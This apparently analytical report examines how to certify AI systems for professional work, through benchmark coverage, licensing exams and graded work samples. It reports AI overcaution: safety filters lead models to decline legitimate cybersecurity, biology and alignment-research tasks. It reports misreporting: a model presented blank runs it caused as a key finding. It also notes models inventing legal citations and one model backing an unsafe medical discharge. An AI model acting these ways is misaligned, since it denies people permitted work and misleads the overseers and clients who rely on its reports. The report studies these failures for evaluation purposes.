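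None of these figures accounts for frequency or harm, and most use a generous definition of coverage. Wang and colleagues count a category as covered if a single test task falls into it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks into O\*NET's 41 general work activities. It assigns MMLU to "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People," but MMLU is a multiple-choice test of mostly academic knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can judge, for example, whether a loan applicant is lying.

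Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that they concentrated on computing and mathematics, a domain with 7.6% of US employment. People do 88% of management tasks digitally, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples came from management. For legal work, the corresponding figures were 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and verify.

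O\*NET also describes human jobs, so even a well-chosen sample of its tasks may leave out the common sense that every worker is assumed to have. The mix of work may also change when an AI system does it. A medical advice system might receive more questions at night than a clinic does, and more from people who have no doctor. Once records of what users ask exist, they are a better source of task weights.

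### Which work should count most?

GDPval covers sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. It includes the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, and its public set has the same number of tasks for every occupation. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a general benchmark should not be based on shares of GDP or on O\*NET's classification. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields where the most capable systems earn high returns, so they think those fields should be tested to track the progress of leading models. Their benchmark, built for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 of these fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

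A certificate's weights should reflect how often clients need a task done and how much they suffer if it goes wrong. AI revenue measures neither, though weighting tasks by it is reasonable for tracking progress. A system that advises tenants facing eviction may earn very little and still do great damage. GDP and wages are poor guides to harm for the same reason, so the criticism of GDPval is partly right. An evaluator who certifies one occupation at a time avoids most of this dispute, because only the weights within that occupation matter.

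Very hard tasks can reveal differences between the strongest models, but a zero on them is weak evidence of whether a model can draft an ordinary lease. On the leaderboard for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, which has 206 tasks, the best model scores 12%, and Kan and colleagues report that almost every model scores zero in finance and law. Hudson gives less weight to benchmarks on which the leading models no longer differ, which makes sense for a bank choosing between models. But a licensing test should still include a task that every candidate gets right if an error would hurt someone.

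### What tests usually leave out

Physical work is usually the first thing a test leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude it, and Hudson found no public benchmarks for physical or managerial activities. In medicine, excluding physical work leaves out everything a physician learns by touching a patient.

Tests also rarely include conversation and teamwork, although most jobs involve both. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, such as getting a client to disclose an embarrassing fact or handing a case over to a colleague. Its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, which is long for a benchmark. But a divorce or a chronic illness can last for years, and an early mistake may not become apparent for months.

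Test prompts also tend to be clearer than real requests. Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public prompts as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues removed details such as where to find the relevant data, which cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better, but a test can only measure this if it includes vague requests.

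A random sample of cases can miss rare emergencies by chance. If an emergency occurs once in 2,000 cases, a sample of 200 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Examiners solve this by deliberately including such cases, as ABIM does.

Finally, few tests check whether a system refuses or refers work when it should. If every task requires a finished product, declining is never the right answer. Systems can also decline work they should do. In GDPx, safety filters lower some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research because the models sometimes decline the work. An evaluator needs both tasks that a careful professional would complete and tasks that one would refuse, with credit for refusing the latter. ABIM's questions are a useful precedent for testing referral, because they focus on recognising, rather than treating, conditions that other specialists usually manage.

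Some omissions also occur in human exams. NCBE found that lawyers considered integrity highly critical, but notes that it is hard to assess reliably. Bar authorities investigate each applicant's character separately, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

### How much could the untested work matter?

Let *c* be the test's coverage, *p* the system's success rate on the work covered, and *q* its success rate on everything else. Its overall success rate *S* is

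*S* = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*

Nobody has measured *q*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two values gives the lowest and highest possible results:

*cp* ≤ *S* ≤ *cp* + (1 − *c*)

If a test covers 60% of the work and the system succeeds on 90% of that, it succeeds on at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all the work, if it fails at everything the test leaves out, and at most 54% + 40% = 94%, if it succeeds at all of it. The width of this range always equals the share of the work the test leaves out, so adding more tasks of the kinds already covered doesn't narrow it. If the standard is 85%, even a perfect score on this test would not prove that the system meets it, because the system might still succeed on only 60% of the work.

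The evaluator can solve the formula for *q* to find how well the system would have to do on the untested work. For the system to reach 85% overall, *q* must be at least (0.85 − 0.54) / 0.4, or 77.5%. Practitioners who know that work can then judge whether this figure is plausible.

These bounds treat *c* and *p* as exact. If the 90% came from 200 randomly chosen tasks, it has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which widens the range to roughly 51.5% to 96.5%. Errors in the map also change the range. If true coverage is 50% rather than 60%, the original range becomes 45% to 95%.

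Assumptions about *q* can narrow the range considerably:

| Assumption about the untested work | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 54% to 94% |
| It is no easier for the system than the tested work | 54% to 90% |
| It is no easier, and the system succeeds on at least 70% of it | 82% to 90% |
| It is exactly as hard | 90% |
| It is no harder | 90% to 94% |

If a test leaves out topics at random, it is fair to assume they are as hard as the ones it includes. For example, if an evaluator draws 60 of 100 equally weighted topics by lottery, the other 40 should be about as hard, apart from sampling error. Most AI benchmarks instead leave out long cases and conversations because these are hard to test. The features that make them hard to test, such as changing facts and the lack of a clear right answer, probably also make them harder to do well. It is then more plausible to assume that the untested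 work is no easier than the tested work. Assuming that it is no harder may suit a test like GDPx, which picks difficult tasks on purpose, but only for untested work of the same kind.

To put a lower bound on *q*, an evaluator needs some evidence from the untested work, but a small sample can be enough. Suppose the evaluator draws 50 of the omitted cases at random and has practitioners play the clients. If the system handles 41 of them well, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on such cases is at least about 70%, provided that the acted cases are as hard as real ones.

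Examiners often rely on the correlation between skills in human candidates to infer skills they haven't tested. An evaluator can check whether this works for AI by hiding the results for one tested area, predicting them from the other areas, and repeating this for many systems. Poor predictions would be a good reason not to extrapolate to untested work, and even accurate ones would support extrapolating only to similar work. An evaluator who can predict a system's tax law results from its contract law results still has little evidence of how it would handle a distressed client.

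Another option is to certify only the tested work, which makes coverage 100% by definition. This works only if users keep to the certified scope. If 10% of requests fall outside it, the test covers 90% of the system's actual work, and the range is 81% to 91%.

### Weighting by harm

Frequency and harm can give very different coverage figures. To weight by harm, the evaluator multiplies each area's share of cases, *f*, by the harm of a typical error there, *h*:

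harm-weighted coverage = (sum of *fh* over tested areas) / (sum of *fh* over all areas)

Suppose a test for a medical advice line covers everything except emergencies, which are 5% of calls. The system advises correctly in 95% of the tested cases, and the standard is 90%. With cases weighted by frequency, the system passes even if it gets every emergency wrong, because 0.95 × 0.95 is just over 90%.

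Suppose that an error in an emergency does 20 times as much harm as any other error. The total weight is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, of which the tested work accounts for 0.95, so coverage drops from 95% to 49%. The bounds become 46% and 98%, where 100% would mean avoiding all the harm that errors could cause. If the 90% standard applies to this measure, the system is no longer guaranteed to pass and could do either. The exact ratio hardly matters here, because the guarantee disappears once an error in an emergency is about 6% more harmful than an error elsewhere.

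Weighting by harm can also help a system. In the earlier example, suppose the untested 40% is clerical work in which errors do a tenth as much harm as in the tested work. The weighting then raises coverage from 60% to 94% and narrows the range from 54%–94% to 84%–91%.

### Reporting untested areas on the certificate

A single score hides all of this, so the certificate should show the map as well as the result. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

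1. Publish the map before testing, with each area's share of cases, its harm weight and the source of both figures.
2. Mark each area as tested, tested only indirectly (for example, by multiple-choice questions about a conversation) or untested. Require a minimum number of tasks, so that one example cannot make an area count as tested.
3. Look for gaps within the tested areas. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding relevant benchmark questions, suggests keeping the broad skill fixed and varying one feature, such as the programming language in a coding test. For an advice line, the feature might be the caller's age.
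4. Ask outside practitioners to check the coverage, and print the strength of the evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) has a simple scale for medical benchmarks: 0 for no evidence of coverage, 1 for a brief content analysis or expert evaluation, and 2 for a comprehensive content analysis together with expert evaluation.
5. Report coverage and bounds by frequency and by harm. Put any narrower estimate next to the assumption behind it.
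6. State what the system must do when it meets a case from an untested area, such as refuse, refer or continue under supervision.
7. Compare the map with real requests once the system is in use, and revise the weights.

The advice line's certificate might list emergencies as untested, state that they account for 5% of calls and about half of the potential harm, and require the system to send those callers to emergency services immediately. The system can follow that rule only if it recognises an emergency, so the evaluator must test recognition even if the certificate excludes treatment.

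## Deciding whether a human licensing exam can be used

An existing licensing exam could save an evaluator much of this work, because its developers have already worked out what the profession involves, written the questions and set a passing score. An AI system can also take the exam in minutes. AI systems have been passing such exams since 2023, but it is much less clear what a pass implies about the system that earned it.

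### What a pass was taken to show

In early 2023, ChatGPT scored close to the passing score on sample questions from the USMLE, and GPT-4 soon exceeded that score by more than 20 points. Also in 2023, GPT-3.5 failed the main American accounting certification exams, but GPT-4 passed them once researchers gave it worked examples and a calculator.

The bar exam got the most attention, because OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysts converted the score more conservatively and put GPT-4 roughly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In Brazil, language models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly in the next stage, where candidates draft a petition. Legal specialists found the drafts incomplete, incoherent or procedurally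 deficient.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026, first circulated in July 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust in AI systems. They point to three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. There is no evidence that the lawyers had relied on an exam result. But candidates never have to supply a citation in a multiple-choice exam, so a pass is little evidence that an AI system won't invent cases.

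AI models now score high on multiple-choice medical questions. Twelve models in *From Small to Large* (2026) averaged 82.3% on 2,576 questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 21 models averaged 75.1% across exams for physicians, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians.

### What measurement invariance requires

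Psychometricians often describe the relation between a score and an ability with a factor model:

*score* = *intercept* + *loading* × *ability* + *error*

The intercept is the average score of candidates whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and the error is everything else that affects the score, including luck. Suppose zero represents the minimally competent professional, and for people the intercept is 60 and the loading is 10. If the passing score is 60, a person one unit below the standard scores 50 on average and almost always fails.

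Now suppose the intercept for AI systems is 75, perhaps because the answer options contain clues that models use and people miss. A system one unit below the standard then averages 65 and usually passes.

The intercept can also be too low. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier study's instructions included a sample answer, which biased some models towards giving that answer. When they simplified the instructions and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of one medical model, Meditron3-70B, rose from 16.8% to 55.8% on the same exams, although its medical knowledge had not changed.

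A difference in loading is harder to spot. Suppose AI systems have the same intercept as people, 60, but a loading of 2. A system exactly at the standard still averages 60, so the passing score looks right, but the exam does little to separate competent systems from incompetent ones. A system one unit below the standard averages 58. If the random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, that system passes about 25% of the time, while an equally weak human passes about once in 2,300 attempts.

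Measurement invariance in this model requires the intercepts, the loadings and the spread of the errors to be the same for people and AI systems, so that those of equal ability have the same distribution of scores. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. It isn't enough to justify using a human passing score for AI, because the intercepts may still differ.

Researchers usually check invariance by estimating the measurement model separately for each group and testing whether the results differ by more than chance. For AI, it is unclear what the group is. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of these derive from a few originals, so they are not comparable to 4,500 separate graduates. Invariance may not hold even among AI models, because developers train some of them much more heavily on exam-like material.

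### How far a personality test carries

Sühr and colleagues conclude that people should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in AI and develop tests specifically for AI instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their demonstration uses a personality questionnaire. One item asks people how much they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). When the researchers gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

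This is good evidence against assuming invariance, but weak evidence about professional exams. The human figures reflect differences between 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 figures reflect random variation in one model's answers. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable. A personality questionnaire also asks for a self-description, which has no right answer, while a licensing exam asks the candidate to do something that resembles part of the job, such as choosing a drug.

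Models' descriptions of themselves may be a poor guide to their behaviour, even when the questionnaire is designed for AI. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about behaviour typical of AI models, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered its 300 items 30 times. The answers were extremely consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. An AI-specific licensing exam would need to be compared with real work, just as a human exam would.

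For a professional exam, a more relevant experiment would have many AI systems and many graduates take the exam and complete independently graded work samples. If the systems did much worse on the work samples than graduates with the same exam scores, the human passing score would be too lenient for AI systems.

### Do different exams measure different abilities?

Correlations between tests can also provide evidence of construct validity. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, and discriminant validity means that they correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. If AI systems rank in the same order on two contract law exams, that is convergent evidence. If they also rank in that order on a pharmacology exam, the law exams may be measuring something more general than law.

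Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for such patterns in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks. The tasks come from a collection of puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard and include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Using a conventional factor model, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. A language model's size predicted about 47% of the variation in that factor.

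Kearns then built a model in which size influences several abilities, and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third accounted for 14%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is a proxy for size.

That conclusion seems too strong. The same split appeared when Kearns used the curves without size, so the curves probably explain most of the change. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48. The new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

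None of the 19 tasks is a professional exam, but the results are a reason not to judge a model's competence by the number of exams it passes. If a large model tends to do well on everything, passing a sixth exam adds little evidence that it is competent in the sixth profession.

One test can sometimes partly substitute for another. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) tested 29 models on translated versions of MMLU, an academic multiple-choice test, and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic countries. Even after accounting for model size and language ability, scores on the Swedish translation helped predict scores on 545 Swedish questions, some of them from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. They did not significantly improve predictions of scores on a test about Swedish people and events, though this may be partly because it was the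 only test without answer options. Still, an evaluator should be wary of using an American exam to certify a system for Swedish practice, particularly in law.

### Changing the questions

Evaluators can find out what a correct answer depends on by changing the question. Lasik and colleagues cite a study in which models saw only the answer options and still beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. They also cite evidence that models sometimes answer medical questions correctly when key parts are missing. The same check works for images. If a system can still diagnose a fracture after the evaluator removes the X-ray, its original answer is poor evidence that it can read X-rays.

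In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 model configurations on medical questions that they had changed in several ways. The table shows their results alongside those of two other experiments.

| Change | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the answer options | 2,576 questions, 12 models | Average falls from 82.3% to 50.9% | *From Small to Large* |
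| Replace the right answer with "none of the above" | 2,382 questions, 23 configurations | 21 lose accuracy; D3-27B, the best overall, falls from 82.5% to 67.0% | Du and colleagues |
| Reorder the options | 8,742 questions, 23 configurations | Google's Gemma 4 31B loses 0.6 points but changes 6.3% of its answers | Du and colleagues |
| Replace the right answer, or ask for every correct statement or option | Drawn from 38,431 exam questions, 21 models | The best model falls from 77.3% to 47.0% | Lasik and colleagues |

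The drop after removing the options is too large to blame on lucky guesses alone. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. A score of 82.3% then implies

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.823, so *k* = 0.764

Guessing would therefore explain about 6 of the 31 points. Much of the rest could come from eliminating poor options, or from recognising an answer that the model would not have produced unaided. People also do both, and these experiments did not measure how far human scores would fall.

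Some of the changes also make the questions harder for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts. When Lasik and colleagues asked for every correct statement, a model got credit only if its whole list was right. A candidate who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would judge all five correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" reveals more, since the patient's actual condition may not be on a physician's initial list. D3-27B chose "none of the above" on only about 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The evaluator also needs questions on which "none of the above" is wrong, because one small medical model in the Polish experiment scored higher after the change by tending to choose that option whether or not it was right.

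Reordering the answer options barely affects the total score because gains and losses nearly cancel out. But a patient's treatment should not depend on the order of a list, so an evaluator should report how many answers change as well as the score.

A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined open models' reasons for rejecting the other options on 108 questions from Spain's residency exam. Depending on the model, between 13% and 38% of correct answers involved rejecting an option for a wrong reason. The models were about as confident in these answers as in the soundly reasoned ones.

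Models released in 2026 still score lower when the right answer is replaced. Du and colleagues tested several, including Gemma 4 31B, which lost 16.4 points, and Qwen3.8-27B, which lost 10.2. But they made the models answer immediately, and a model that can reason first may notice more often that the right answer is missing. Neither they nor Lasik and colleagues tested the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an evaluator would have to repeat the experiment on any of them submitted for certification.

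### Leaked questions

A system's training data may include questions from the exam, a problem known as contamination. Even a small share of leaked questions can turn a failing score into a passing one. If a system has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions and answers 70% of the other questions correctly, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 73%, enough to pass if the passing score is 72%.

Lasik and colleagues checked for contamination in several ways, including the Data Contamination Quiz, which shows a model the original wording of a question alongside altered versions and asks it to pick the original. A model that does this much more often than chance has probably seen the questions. Using 200 questions from each year, they estimated contamination for Qwen3.5-35B at about 9% for 2015, 6% for 2020 and 10% for 2026. Leaks should have affected the newest exams least, but 2026 had the highest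 estimate, so the estimates may largely reflect error in the method. The researchers also searched the web and found few of the questions from the physicians' final exam and none from the specialist exams. The quiz detects exposure to the questions, but a model could have seen a question without its answer.

The more reliable approach is to write new questions after the developer has finished training the system, then compare its scores on the new and old questions. Karp and colleagues made this comparison using the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, using a search system for laws and past rulings, scored 88.4% on earlier exams and 74% on the new one.

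A leak is one possible explanation for that drop, but there are others. The researchers had tuned the search system on the old exams, and the examiners told them that the exams differed in difficulty. The new exam also had only 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Without the search system, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 77.9% to 72%. Memorised answers should have helped the model at least as much in that setup, so tuning may explain more of the drop than a leak does.

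### Knowledge without judgment

Candidates for the Polish exam must also write a judgment, so the exam is a useful test of how much we can infer from a knowledge score. Candidates need a law degree, a further legal qualification and at least five years' experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to decide a case in writing, and finally attend an interview. Karp and colleagues tested three models on the first two parts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates and did not see the questions in advance. The official examiners marked the judgments.

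| Model | Knowledge test | Written judgment (50 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37/100 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 70% | 8/100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% (answered 30 of 50 in time; 20 correct) | 30/100 |

GPT-4.1 and Bielik were four points apart on knowledge and 29 points apart on the judgment. All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, although the search system gave them access to precedents that human candidates did not have. They cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions and got the composition of the adjudicating panel wrong. GPT-4.1 also raised a legal problem that the case did not contain. The examiners would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors, regardless of their marks.

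GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional and at first impressed the examiners. An AI grader gave it 88 out of 100 but gave even Bielik 85, a problem covered in the discussion of work samples. On a separate set of 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at formal checks, such as finding dates and confirming that someone had paid the fee, so it could have helped a judge even though it was unfit to replace one.

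This was one exam with one written case, and developers have released much stronger models since 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a current system would pass. They do show that a system can score respectably on legal knowledge and still fail completely to apply the law. Brazil's bar exam produced a similar result.

### When to require an exam

Human exams still have several advantages that few tests made for AI combine. Their rules and blueprints are usually public, so outsiders can see what a pass covers, and examiners can keep the questions secret until exam day. Thousands of graduates have taken them, which gives evaluators a well-understood human comparison. Someone other than the AI's developer sets the passing score, often by the Angoff method.

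Exams are also good at revealing missing knowledge. In *PeruMedQA* (2025), every model tested missed the same 190 of 8,380 questions from Peruvian medical exams, most often in surgical fields. An evaluator should first check the answer key and the questions themselves, since physicians who reviewed exam questions for Lasik and colleagues rejected some as poor or outdated. If the key is right and the question concerns something a surgeon must know, the evaluator needs no theory of machine intelligence to conclude that the models have a gap in their knowledge.

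A fail can therefore be much more informative than a pass. Suppose half of all candidate systems are competent, and that 98% of competent systems and 60% of incompetent ones pass the exam. A pass raises the probability that a system is competent from 50% to only 62% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.60) = 0.62), while a fail lowers it to about 5%. If only 10% of incompetent human candidates pass and the other figures are the same, a pass raises the probability that a human is competent to 91%. These rates are invented, and estimating the real ones would require independent evidence of how well the systems work.

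An evaluator can reasonably make a pass a necessary condition when:

- the exam covers knowledge that the system needs for the work on the certificate, in the country where it will do that work;
- the questions are new or have stayed secret, and the system can use the same reference materials as it will in practice;
- the evaluator has tried the format on practice questions, so that a low score is unlikely to come from confusing instructions;
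- practitioners have reviewed the questions the system missed and removed any with a wrong or outdated key.

When much of the exam falls outside the certificate's scope, the evaluator should require a minimum score on the relevant questions rather than a pass on the whole exam. A system that only reads electrocardiograms doesn't need to know obstetrics, so failing it for getting obstetrics questions wrong would be a false fail. The evaluator should also exclude questions that test memory of rules the system will always be able to look up, provided a separate test checks whether the system finds and applies the right ones.

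A pass should not count as sufficient, even on an exam that meets every condition on the list. If the profession's exam includes a written or practical part, the system should have to pass that part separately, so that a high multiple-choice score cannot make up for bad judgment.

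## Testing on samples of real work and grading the results

The written judgment in the Polish exam was a work sample, and researchers have since built much larger tests of this kind for AI systems. The best systems' headline results on these tests range from 2.5% to about 74%. Some of that range reflects differences in task difficulty, but a surprising amount reflects differences in scoring methods.

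### Building the test

Someone who does the job has to write the tasks. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion or other recognition, then screened them with an interview, a background check and a quiz. These experts averaged 14 years' experience. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already finished, which had typically taken days or weeks. A finished project contains complications nobody would think to invent, but it may be confidential, and its author may have known things that aren't in the files.

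The evaluator then has to decide how much to tell the system. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance, with requests about as short as a colleague's email. In one task, a client's first fund reports are due out that day, and the sender asks if anything should stop them. The system gets 13 files of prices, emails and reports. One share price is in South African cents, but somebody has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The request contains no hint of the error. DAYJOB's healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, many of them irrelevant, compared with an average of 337 words and about one file for GDPval's public tasks.

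Other practitioners check each task before any system sees it. GDPval's tasks went through five human reviews on average. For Agents' Last Exam, engineers do a trial run, then a committee of experts checks the reference answer and whether the marking is impossibly narrow or too lenient. Sun and colleagues require checkable results, so they exclude a task such as designing a role-playing game but allow reproducing an existing one, which is a different job. This requirement makes the marking more reliable but tilts the test towards jobs with a known answer.

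The rubric for the fund task has 20 criteria. To meet them, a system has to find the pricing error, put its size at about $25.7 million and recommend holding the reports until someone corrects it. It must also not flag another share price that looks odd but is correct. About 16% of DAYJOB's healthcare criteria and 8% of its public finance criteria are prohibitions like this one. Without them, a system could score well by flagging everything.

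Finally, the evaluator sets the tools and limits. In DAYJOB, every model gets a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, with no web access and at most six hours per attempt. Each model is told to produce its best-supported work without asking for clarification. This keeps attempts comparable, but a careful analyst might well phone the client with questions, and the test can't show whether a system knows when to ask.

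Work samples leak just as exam questions do. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to gradually rotate in the rest. Finley and colleagues published all 50 healthcare tasks with their rubrics and asked developers not to train on them. Publishing every task is good for research, but an evaluator issuing certificates would need tasks that no developer has seen.

### Is it as good as a colleague's work?

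GDPval's graders work in the same occupation as the tasks they grade. Each grader reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes over an hour. For each of the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues had three graders judge each of three attempts per model, which gave nine comparisons. The best early model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human professional's work 47.6% of the time. OpenAI has since reported a rate of about 74% for a newer model.

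GDPval's comparison is demanding in one way. The human work came from experienced people, and the tasks had been through several rounds of revision, so the AI's single attempt was probably compared with work more polished than an ordinary first draft. Newly licensed professionals might also lose most of these comparisons. Nobody has published their win rate on GDPval, so it is unclear what win rate would correspond to minimal competence. An evaluator could find out by including beginners' work in the same blind comparisons.

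The comparison is also lenient in one way, because a ranking does not record how bad the losing work was. A system that wins 74 of 100 comparisons could lose the other 26 narrowly, or it could recommend something ruinous in five of them. Appearance also affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Graders for a certificate should also have to say whether a client could safely use the work as it is.

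The Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, also relies on human judgement. Finley and colleagues cite an automation rate of 2.5% for the best agent, meaning it completed about one project in forty to an acceptable standard. That figure dates from 2025, and newer models have probably improved on it. GDPval's figure from the same year was much higher, at 47.6%, and I doubt the scoring rule explains much of the difference.

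 Both tests use a professional's standard, so the choice of projects is the likelier cause.

### How much of the rubric does it meet?

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the context a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without human help.

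Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee. They also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models. A report like that could meet most of a rubric's criteria and still reach the wrong conclusion.

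Newer models have also fallen short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping it makes sense for tracking progress, but it means the 65% covers only work that is still difficult for models.

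### Does it meet every criterion?

DAYJOB has the strictest rule, under which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Finley and colleagues ran 30 model configurations, with five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 11.6% and 21.5%. The median configuration passed 0.6% of attempts in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

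Some failures are alarming under any scoring rule. In one healthcare task, a clinician is about to send a patient home with steroids for "textbook" Bell's palsy, a usually harmless facial weakness, and asks for an interpretation of the lab results. The chart mentions neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and an impending stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a possible vascular cause but continued, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary," and its response supported the discharge. In the fund task, the same model found two small pricing problems but missed the $25.7 million one.

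Agents' Last Exam also reports full passes. When Sun and colleagues released it, systems fully passed an average of less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. The strongest combination, GPT-5.5 using OpenAI's Codex software, passed less than 10% of the tasks in that tier and less than half of those in the easiest. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

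| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Graders rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% at release, later about 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelance project is done to an acceptable standard | 2.5% (2025) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | No pass mark; average share of criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| DAYJOB | Every criterion met | 24.7% healthcare, 23.9% finance |
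| DAYJOB, relaxed | At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% healthcare, 58.3% finance |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | Full pass | Under 10% (GPT-5.5) |

The two DAYJOB rows describe the same attempts by the same model. GDPx, the benchmark of high-revenue fields, is similarly sensitive to how results are scored. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra now leads with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. They also publish a second leaderboard that gives partial credit in law and finance and leaves out the three fields affected by safety filters. They think either leaderboard could be defended as the correct one.

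### How 98% becomes 38%

DAYJOB's healthcare rubrics have a median of about 48 criteria. Suppose a system meets each of 48 criteria with probability 0.98, and that the outcomes are independent. Its average rubric score is 98%. Its chance of meeting all of them is

0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38

A system with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion fully passes 38% of its attempts. At 97%, it fully passes 23%, close to what Claude Opus 5.5 achieved.

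DAYJOB's figures contradict the assumption that criteria are missed independently. If Opus 5.5 missed each criterion independently about 3% of the time, nearly all its healthcare attempts would meet at least 90% of the criteria, but only 62.4% did. Its errors must therefore cluster, so that some attempts miss many criteria and others miss none. This makes sense, because an analyst who doesn't notice that a figure is in the wrong currency will also get the total, the recommendation and the covering memo wrong.

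The full pass rate depends heavily on how errors cluster. With 48 criteria and an average score of 98%, it could range from 4%, if no attempt contained more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same few attempts. Evaluators should report both the average score and the full pass rate, because neither can be calculated from the other.

Neither score reflects which criterion the system missed. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits everyone's budget, diet and travel time. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the files they had relied on. The criterion was fair, since the request had asked for those files. Omitting sources matters little when choosing a restaurant, but an auditor's job includes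 being able to say where a figure came from.

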